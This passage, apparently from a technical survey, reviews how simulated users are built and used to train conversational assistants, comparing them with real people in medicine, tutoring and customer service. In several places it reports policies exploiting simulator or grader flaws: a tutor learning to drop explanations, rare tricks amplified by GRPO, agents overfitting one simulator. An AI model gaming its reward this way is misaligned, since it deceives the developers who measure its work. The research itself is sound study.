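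| Recommended something dangerous, adversarial cases | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency, adversarial cases | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model improved most clearly at asking the right questions, but it still missed a critical one in more than 40 percent of the adversarial cases. Its gain in diagnosis, from 81.0 to 88.0, is less certain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. The automated rubric used in the evaluation also supplied the training rewards, and Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to favor the trained model.

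Tests with other simulators and scoring methods gave smaller or less certain gains. On two sets of cases from the AgentClinic benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. Another benchmark, CRAFT-MD, presents the same cases both as complete written descriptions and as conversations. When the models had to name the diagnosis themselves, accuracy rose from 81.3 to 84.5 percent with the full description and from 58.1 to 62.8 percent in conversation. Training narrowed the gap between the two formats by only about 1.5 points, from 23.2 to 21.7.

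The best evidence comes from doctors who compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had conducted which. They preferred the trained model's consultation in 87.6 percent of pairs and the untrained model's in 10.3 percent. The trained model's advantage was greatest in gathering information, where they preferred it in 90.7 percent of pairs. They rated more than half of the pairs as equal on the safety of the treatment plan. The doctors' judgments didn't come from the training rubric, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to score well with the automated grader.

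None of ResidencyRL's tests involved real patients. The doctors read consultations with simulated patients, and a language model played the patient even in the AgentClinic cases based on hospital records. The doctors found nearly all of the simulated conversations realistic, but they could judge the quality of care only from the written text. Cancer specialists who reviewed a separate set of consultations noticed that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues say that tests with human actors and studies in clinics are still needed to find out whether the skills transfer to real patients.

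## How simulated users differ from real people

The doctors who reviewed ResidencyRL's consultations found nearly all the simulated patients realistic. But a realistic transcript shows only that the patient's replies suited the questions the model asked. Training also depends on how the replies would have changed if the model had asked different questions. Most simulated users are ordinary assistant models instructed to role-play a person, and their replies often change in ways that a person's wouldn't.

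### Five faults and their effects

In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, published in July 2025, Lin and Tomlin describe five faults of role-played simulators. Each fault removes a difficulty that real people present, so the assistant earns nothing for learning to handle it:

| Fault of the simulator | Example | What the assistant doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Knows too much | A "beginner" in linear algebra understands every explanation at once | How to teach |
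| Remembers everything | A user takes in a 10,000-line code change in one go | How to divide work into parts that a person can check |
| Volunteers information | A patient recites every symptom in its instructions | How to ask good questions |
| Has no stable beliefs | A user changes position for reasons that wouldn't move a person | How to convince people with good reasons |
| Has no real goal | A shopper accepts the first reasonable product | How to find out what the buyer needs |

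Some of these differences come from how developers build simulators. Assistant training rewards a model for being helpful, and the instructions for playing a patient have to contain all the relevant facts, so the model has difficulty simulating someone who remembers a symptom only when asked in the right way. Using a weaker model doesn't easily fix this, because its mistakes differ from a person's. Lin and Tomlin argue from examples and give no measurements, but later experiments have tested several of their claims.

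### A student who accepts any explanation

Suppose a tutor is trained on a simulation of the student who wrote that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and it gets a reward of 1 if the simulated student ends with the right answer. In four of eight rollouts, the tutor explains why the fractions need a common denominator. In the other four, it only tells the student to try again. If the simulator produces 5/6 every time, all eight rollouts get a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor explaining over telling the student to try again.

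A reward for speed makes this worse. With the discounting that Qian's team found helpful (γ = 0.9), a success on turn 2 scores 0.90 and a success on turn 6 scores 0.59. If the careful explanations take six turns and the bare corrections take two, GRPO gives the corrections an advantage of +1 and the explanations −1, so the tutor learns to stop explaining.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven models for this fault. They told each model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave it one of three kinds of feedback. For a student who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately, targeted feedback explains the need for a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake, and generic feedback only says that the answer is wrong. On arithmetic problems, the simulated students switched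 to the correct answer this often:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

Telling the models to consider whether the feedback fitted the student's reasoning made little difference. When asked to write out the mistaken reasoning first, several models did so convincingly but abandoned it at the first correction. The study didn't include real students. Some of them would also find their mistake after hearing "try again", but it's hard to believe that advice about the wrong mistake would help 94 percent of them.

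Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with real ones. In Norway, 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered reading questions and got an average of 69 percent correct. Six models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes, averaged between 96 and 99 percent. The pupils' scores also varied widely, while the models' scores clustered so near the top that random guessing came closer to the pupils' spread than any model did. The gap narrowed when the researchers made the simulator reduce each text to a limited number of statements and answer from those alone.

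*StudentSim* (2026) describes a study in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

### Why training finds the faults

A developer who reads a sample of conversations may never see a simulator's worst fault. Suppose that in one conversation in a thousand, the tutor writes something odd that makes the simulator give the right answer. A developer who reads 100 conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing this, but a training run with 10,000 groups of eight attempts will include about 80 such conversations. When the other seven attempts in a group fail, the attempt with the trick gets an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes the trick more common, as it does when a policy exploits a reward model.

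In a customer service experiment reported in *LOGIGEN* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. They set the simulator to a low temperature in one run, which made its wording nearly predictable, and to a higher temperature in another for more variety. The model trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner.

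When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that policy's success on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its success with DeepSeek as the customer stayed high. The policy trained with the more varied customer avoided this decline with GPT-4.1 and eventually did better. The reward was an exact check of the database, so a lenient judge can't explain the decline. But GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment shows only that a policy can adapt too closely to one simulator.

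### A comparison with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with three conversations per task. GPT-5.2 was the assistant for both these people and 31 simulators.

The researchers summarized each simulator's resemblance to people in an index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six scores. Four of these concern behavior: style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. They come from simple counts, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If the count is M for the simulator and H for people, the match is

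100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Twenty-nine percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's when it simulated users. This gives a match score of 100 × 2 × 1/30, or about 7. The fifth score measures how closely the assistant's success rate with simulated users matches its success rate with people across five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated users and people gave the assistant afterward.

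When the researchers compared groups of people with each other in this way, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

The transcripts contain examples of the differences behind the scores. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed only those and finished in eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong reservation. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and went along with a change to a different booking.

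Such customers are easier to serve. The assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest.

The simulators also tended to rate the assistant too highly. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the assistant again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. If these ratings served as the reward, an assistant that people found robotic would already score well, and its reward could rise little if it improved. However, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task was complete.

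People also disagreed with the database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that passed. Neither measure is a complete record of what happened, because τ-bench contains some faulty tasks and a customer can't see the database. Dana thanked the assistant after it exchanged her shoes for the wrong size, so she would have reported a success.

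The size of the gap depends on the simulator and on the people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant in τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. When real people did 18 of the tasks, its success rate was 50.6 percent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average difference from the simulated results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

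Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation made the hardest tasks look harder than they were with people. Part of this result probably comes from how they chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if all five simulated runs failed, which happens about a third of the time even when the true success rate is 20 percent.

Participants in both studies were playing roles and had no shoes or flights of their own at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for real ones. Training with simulated customers would therefore make a hard sell seem less risky than it is.

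### Behavior that simulators capture, miss and invent

A simulator could match people's average behavior and still make every user alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared real and simulated users across the whole range of behavior. The study used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. A language model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with another assistant.

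Next, a language model described the user's behavior in every conversation without mentioning the topic. It covered six aspects, including how the user made requests, supplied background and responded to answers. The researchers converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behavior. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, two sums measure the mismatch:

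missed behavior: Σ P(c) log [P(c)/Q(c)]

invented behavior: Σ Q(c) log [Q(c)/P(c)]

Suppose there are only two clusters, terse users and everyone else, and 30 percent of real users but 1 percent of simulated ones are terse. The first sum is 0.78 and the second is 0.31. The first is larger because the simulator's main error is that it rarely produces terse users. If 30 percent of simulated users and 1 percent of real users were terse, the two values would swap.

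All 24 simulators missed many behaviors of real users and invented many others. On a combined measure, where 0 means identical behavior, real users differed from other real users with similar goals by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the general-purpose models, differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.466 in writing. In coding, it reproduced the behavior of users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it missed terse messages and blunt orders and invented greetings, farewells and effusive thanks. Some of the gap may come from the assistants, since the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulators talked to a Qwen model.

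The researchers also tested pairs of simulators, choosing one at random to play the user in each conversation. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226 in coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 in writing. Other pairs did worse than the better of their two simulators alone. A pair can produce only behavior that at least one of its simulators produces, and many simulators behaved much more like each other than like people. For the same reason, testing an assistant with a second simulator can miss a fault that the two simulators share.

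### Instructions, personas and larger models

Lin and Tomlin doubt that telling a simulated user to be more difficult will help much. A developer who writes "don't say X unless asked" has to foresee every detail a user might not volunteer, and might almost as well tell the assistant to ask more questions. Telling a simulated shopper to be persistent makes it stubborn without giving it reasons to persist.

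Zhou and colleagues tried a broader set of instructions with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new persona was to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Some of the results:

| Measure | People | Standard instructions | New persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
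| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The simulator became less polite but expressed too much uncertainty, and it showed less emotion even though it was told to show frustration. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error in predicting the assistant's success rate rose from 18 to 29 points. The test used only one set of instructions on one model, so a better set might work.

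*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) tested newer models on WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Simulators wrote the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1 percent of each. These results suggest why general instructions to be difficult can fail to make simulators push back when real users would.

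Luna was thus more argumentative than people, but it mostly disputed statements that a language-model judge considered wrong, even when it was supposed to hold those opinions itself. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The user then repeated the argument, but Luna, responding in the user's place, corrected the physics.

Giving Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it respond differently to challenges and endorsements. Instructing it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored most of that difference. However, when the judge considered a challenge wrong, Luna still disputed it about as often as before. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements without special instructions but pushed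 back about twice as often as people.

Using larger models doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic either. In the experiments on feedback and reading, more capable models simulated pupils less convincingly. In Zhou's study, newer GPT models were generally better simulators, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Yet in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real people among the general-purpose models. A simulator's realism depends on the task and on what researchers measure.

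### How much realism a task needs

A simulator may not need to resemble people in every way. Lin and Tomlin suggest that "partial models" could be enough if they reproduce the behavior that matters for a task. In the shoe exchange, Dana's politeness may do no harm as long as she gives her size only when the assistant asks.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports this argument. Suppose a good explanation works for 60 percent of real students and a poor one for 30 percent. A simulator with rates of 90 and 60 percent is far too easy, but it preserves the 30-point gap, and subtracting the group's average removes most of the effect of the inflated rates. GPT-OSS-120B's rates of 96 and 94 percent are a problem because they are nearly equal. The formula used earlier to compare two styles of tutoring gives about 40 conversations of each kind to distinguish 60 percent from 30, and about 1,860 to distinguish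 96 from 94.

Zhou's results also show that a simulator can be realistic in one respect but not in another. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the assistant's success rates differed from those with real people no more than they differed between groups of real people, but Claude's overall index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors most like a human, but its error in predicting the assistant's success rate was twice as large. The overall index averages six scores, so it can't show whether a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose.

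Developers can test a simulator by varying what the assistant does and checking whether the simulator's responses change as much as people's. For example, they could randomly assign real students to receive targeted or misaligned feedback, then check whether the difference in results is the same for simulated students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) recommends comparing simulated students with real learners on which errors they make, how long their misconceptions last and how they recover.

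This test covers only the replies the developer thought to try, and training may lead the policy to produce others. The more direct test is to train an assistant with the simulator and let people use it, as Suh and colleagues did in their comparison with 283 people. *MIMESIS* (2026) proposes judging simulators by how closely they resemble people and how well the policies trained with them transfer. To reduce the amount of testing with people, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Developers would need to repeat that check as training continues, because a policy that works well with people at step 600 may have learned to exploit the simulator by step 1,000.

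## Simulators trained on human conversations

Developers can also build a simulated user by training a model to imitate people, as Carroll's team did for its artificial cooks. A learned simulator is trained to write the kind of messages people send to language models, and public collections of chats contain hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Predicting the user's next message

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a simulator called UserLM on WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Mehri's team used for comparison. UserLM learns to write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's.

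Suh and colleagues, who later used the same method, give an example of the training data. A user asks for help turning a website into a PDF, and the assistant lists some steps to follow. The user writes "Can you do that for me?", the assistant apologizes that it can only handle text, and the user leaves. The model learns from this conversation to predict the opening message from a summary of the user's goal, the second message from the goal and the first exchange, and a special end marker from the whole conversation. The end marker is there because people usually stop writing without saying goodbye.

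Training minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(uₜ | I, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, I is the summary of the goal, and u and a are the user's and the assistant's messages. The sum runs over every user message in the data, including the end markers, and the assistant's messages serve only as context. The penalty for a message is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, and a token the model gave a probability of 0.2 adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Lowering the total makes the model assign a higher probability to the messages people wrote.

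This is ordinary imitation. Reinforcement learning comes later, when developers freeze the simulator and train an assistant to talk with it.

A developer needs to give the simulator a summary of the user's goal to steer it toward a task. The summary has to be vague, because the simulator will copy out one that includes every detail. Naous and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o summarize each conversation without its specifics. They trained the simulator on 343,951 conversations and tested it on conversations from other users.

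A common measure of fit is perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of chats, UserLM with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size and family. The team also compared how the simulators behaved:

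| Measure (0–100) | GPT-4o in the user's role | UserLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Keeping to the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Refusing to be diverted from the request | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Looking human-written to an AI detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |

In the test of the user's role, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then answered its own question in about 61 percent of cases.

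As the assistant on a set of mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent when another copy of it played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people took part in these tasks, so the experiment can't show which figure is closer to the score with real users. UserLM revealed about 76 percent of the required information, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o, and often added demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but a simulated user that never mentions a necessary fact can make a task impossible by mistake.

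### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues tested whether training with a more realistic user simulator produces a better assistant. They used GRPO to train copies of the same assistant, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and varied only the simulated user. Each conversation had at most five user messages. Two language models scored each conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward.

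All four simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The basic role-played simulator followed instructions and wrote every message, including the opening one. The second began with a real person's opening message from WildChat and role-played the rest. The third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. All attempts in a GRPO group had the same persona, since otherwise an attempt could get a low advantage just because its simulated user was difficult. The fourth was a learned simulator. It was trained on 268,636 WildChat conversations and also began with real opening messages.

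The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users, each with a checklist for judging the response. Three language models that had played no part in training did the judging:

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
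| Role-play with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The team then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
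|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Learned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Learned simulator against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the basic role-played simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but produced no improvement that people could detect. This is the clearest evidence so far that the choice of simulator affects how well an assistant works with real people.

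The comparison is flawed because the basic simulator wrote its own opening messages while the learned one started from real ones, so the participants' choices reflect the difference in openings as well as the difference in simulators. The WildBench results separate the two effects. Real openings alone raised the win rate against the untrained assistant from 55.4 to 59.9 percent, and the learned simulator's more realistic replies raised it to 68.4. But WildBench relies on LLM judges, and its requests come from the same collection as the learned simulator's training data, which may favor that simulator. The participants also did not compare the learned simulator's assistant with its closest rival, the one trained on personas.

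Training with role-played simulators can also help real users. The basic simulator used instructions from *CollabLLM*, whose training raised people's satisfaction. The two projects assigned rewards differently, so the simulator may not be the only reason their results differed.

On WildBench, the assistant trained with the learned simulator outperformed the basic role-play assistant most in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). The two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The learned simulator's assistant also didn't differ significantly from the untrained assistant in numerical accuracy or code correctness. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks depends on problem-solving ability, which the training conversations did little to develop.

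Participants often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and more attentive to context, though some found its replies too long. A model with 3 billion parameters has a lot of room to improve at conversation, so a much stronger assistant might gain less from the same training.

### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Making the simulator larger helped only when it had learned from people. The table gives win rates against the untrained assistant on WildBench:

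| Simulator | Underlying model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with personas | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75.0% |

The differences among the role-played simulators are within the margin of error. Among the learned simulators, only the increase to 32 billion parameters made a clear difference. Suh and colleagues propose that a larger model makes role-play more fluent but not more human, while it makes a learned simulator fit real messages more closely. Perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.01 as the learned simulators grew, which supports the second part of this explanation.

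The team also had each assistant talk with simulators it hadn't trained with. One of these was a second learned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations, about 90 percent of them with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini. Two LLM judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

| Simulator in the test | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
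| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The basic role-play assistant looked as good as any other when tested only with its own simulator, but it trailed by almost ten points with the second learned simulator. The second result agrees with people's preferences, so testing across simulators may be an inexpensive way to catch an assistant that has adapted too closely to one of them. However, one study is weak evidence for this approach, and the two learned simulators may share faults because they share a data source and training method.

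### Thoughts that users don't write down

Conversation logs contain what people wrote but not what they thought of the replies. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected both in *ThoughtTrace*. They had 1,058 people do everyday tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 language models, and write private notes on why they sent a message or how they felt about a reply. The dataset has 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations. One user preparing for a trip noted that the assistant's checklist was generic and ignored the conference they were attending, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

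Such silent dissatisfaction was common. The notes revealed about 1,000 unsatisfactory replies, compared with about 450 from the messages alone. Language models also had trouble guessing the notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means partial overlap, three leading models averaged 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. When the models could read the notes, their predictions of the user's next message improved from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100, which is still low.

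The notes are limited as evidence because people can report only what they are aware of, and Jin and colleagues warn that having to write thoughts down may change them.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to write a private evaluation before each reply. It has five parts: a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether the user will criticize or praise it, and a summary of that feedback in a few words. If z is the evaluation, u the next message and c the conversation so far, the simulator learns

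P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

In one example, the assistant misunderstands a user's request for a browser extension. The evaluation records the misunderstanding and a rating of 2, but the message is only "try something different", so a judge that sees just the message has to infer both.

The rating can also serve as the reward, so training doesn't need a separate judge. The team tested this with GRPO on a Qwen2.5 assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, using simulators with 4 billion. Every conversation began with a real opening message, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the results on WildBench:

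| Simulator | Source of reward | Checklist items satisfied | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-played | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-played | Simulator's rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Learned, messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Learned, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Learned, with evaluations | Simulator's rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

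Using the learned simulator's rating as the reward cut compute by 55 percent without lowering the score. The saving came from dropping the 14-billion-parameter judge, and using the role-played simulator's rating saved just as much. With either source of reward, replacing the role-played simulator with the learned one that writes evaluations raised the score by only about one point. This is somewhat more than the variation between test runs of the same assistant, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.0 points.

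WildChat contains no private evaluations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro generated all 238,636 of them. Jin's team had tested the same model on guessing users' reactions, and it scored only 2.87 out of 5, even though it was usually given the user's next message. Gemini also graded the trained assistants, so an assistant might score well partly by matching Gemini's assumptions about what satisfies users.

One check compared the simulators' ratings with those real people had given to 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.38 to 0.40 for the learned simulators (1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.24 to 0.34 for role-played simulators of the same sizes. The difference was statistically significant for the two smaller sizes. The learned simulators' ratings therefore contain some information about what people think, but they also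 contain many errors that a policy could exploit.

### Written criticism of the simulator

A simulator can learn by trial and error if something scores its behavior. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a single number is too little to learn from, because one can't tell from a score of 0.6 that a simulated user was too polite. Their model, Ditto, writes a draft, which an LLM judge scores and criticizes in words. Ditto then writes a second version using the criticism, and the drafts and revisions form one GRPO group.

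Suppose two drafts score 0.2 and 0.4 and their revisions score 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the drafts get advantages of −1.34 and −0.45, and the revisions get +0.45 and +1.34. The update makes the revisions more likely in response to the original prompt, without the criticism, so the model learns to write the better version on the first attempt.

On ten tests of simulating people, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 0.533 to 0.726, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO. Ditto scored higher than ordinary GRPO on a test of writing user messages (0.930 vs. 0.863) but slightly lower on a test of reproducing students' mistakes (0.560 vs. 0.580). Each test used about 100 examples, so small differences on a single test could be due to chance.

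The larger problem is that the judge decides what good behavior is. In one bargaining exercise, the criticism explained how the simulated seller could have closed the sale. Following this advice would make the simulator a better negotiator, but many real sellers haggle badly. Sun and colleagues tested Ditto with benchmarks and LLM judges, but didn't use it to train an assistant. When *MIMESIS* later measured behavior in τ-bench, Ditto scored 70.8 on a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, while GPT-5.5 with ordinary instructions scored 76.7.

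### Difficult users

*MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, combines several of these methods to train simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The simulators first learned to predict people's messages from 21.2 million examples. They then trained on the *ThoughtTrace* conversations, with people's own notes as the private thoughts, and finally with reinforcement learning on 24 simulation tasks.

The notes restored the reasoning and accuracy that the model lost in the first stage. Before this training, the larger model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before answering and correctly predicted a student's wrong answer 60.7 percent of the time. Training on messages alone cut the reasoning to 56 words and the accuracy to 25.7 percent, because the logs contain replies but not the thinking behind them. With the notes and reinforcement learning, the model wrote 583 words and reached 63.0 percent.

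One of the 24 tasks teaches 13 kinds of difficult behavior that GPT-5.6 identified in the *ThoughtTrace* conversations. They include judging a reply by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the work has started, ignoring a clarifying question, and leaving out a fact and then blaming the assistant for not knowing it. The simulator plays a customer who behaves in one of these ways, and the reward is

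(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

where e measures whether the behavior appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n whether it seems natural, and c whether it fits the facts of the case. The reward drops by half if the simulator describes the behavior instead of showing it, which the larger model did in 41 percent of its early attempts. A third of the cases have no assigned behavior, so that the simulator doesn't learn to be difficult all the time. Consistency with the facts counts for little. A customer who scores 1 on everything else and 0 on consistency still earns 0.9.

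*MIMESIS* also reports how much the choice of simulator affects test results. With GPT-5.5 as a fixed customer-service agent in τ-bench, the success rate was 63.6 percent with real users and between 82.4 and 84.4 percent when leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the customer. With small Qwen models that had no simulator training, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. With the purpose-built simulators, it was always within 10.3 points of the human figure. At matching levels of difficulty, success rates with the larger MIMESIS model differed from those with people by 6.9 points on average, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 as the customer.

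However, Zhou and colleagues reported the same figure, 63.6 percent, for GPT-5.2 with real users. If both figures come from the same conversations, part of the gap reflects a newer and stronger agent, and a simulator that held GPT-5.5 to 63.6 percent would then be unrealistically difficult. In a separate test, a language model could also still tell MIMESIS conversations from human ones about 89 percent of the time.

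The project then used Qian's environments to train an agent with 8 billion parameters, and tested it with nine simulators that weren't used in its training. The agent scored higher with all nine after training with MIMESIS as the user than after training with GPT-5.5, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

Another method that uses the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, a coach model reads these thoughts and the simulated user's next message, then writes a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent rereads the original reply with the note. If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, it gets a weight of 0.88 in an extra imitation step, but if the probability falls to 0.1, the weight is only 0.03. The agent thus learns which parts of its reply to keep, and it doesn't need the notes after training.

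All nine test users were language models. Real people provided the messages and notes that MIMESIS learned from and the τ-bench results it was compared with, but they didn't use the trained agents. Among these projects, only Suh's had people use assistants trained with different simulators.

### Old logs and new assistants

The WildChat conversations behind Suh's main simulator took place between April 2023 and May 2024, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. People used to those models may have asked for less, or given up sooner, than people who now hand whole projects to an agent. The assistant trained with this simulator kept its lead when the test simulator came from later conversations, so the age of the data didn't cancel the benefit. But both sets of conversations are open-ended chats in English. Suh and colleagues doubt that their simulator could play a τ-bench customer, which requires following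 long instructions about the case.

Training creates a similar problem even with recent logs. As the assistant changes, it writes replies unlike any in the data, and the simulator has to predict how people would react without similar examples. The assistant can then learn to exploit the wrong predictions. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a turn or two, so that errors have less time to build up. But a clarifying question may help only several turns later, after the simulation has stopped. They also suggest releasing the improved assistant from time to time, collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator on them, but this requires some of the work with people that simulation was supposed to avoid.

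## Learning from recorded interactions

Conversation logs can also train an assistant directly, without a simulated user. A shop may have 100,000 old conversations between customers and staff, with a record of how each one ended. A model trained only to imitate the staff will copy their mistakes as well as their skill. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded outcomes to favor the replies that worked.

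If an agent guessed that Dana needed size 8.5 instead of asking her, the log doesn't contain the answer she would have given. To estimate how well a new policy would have performed, a developer therefore has to find conversations in which a person or an agent already did what the new policy would do.

### Reweighting old conversations

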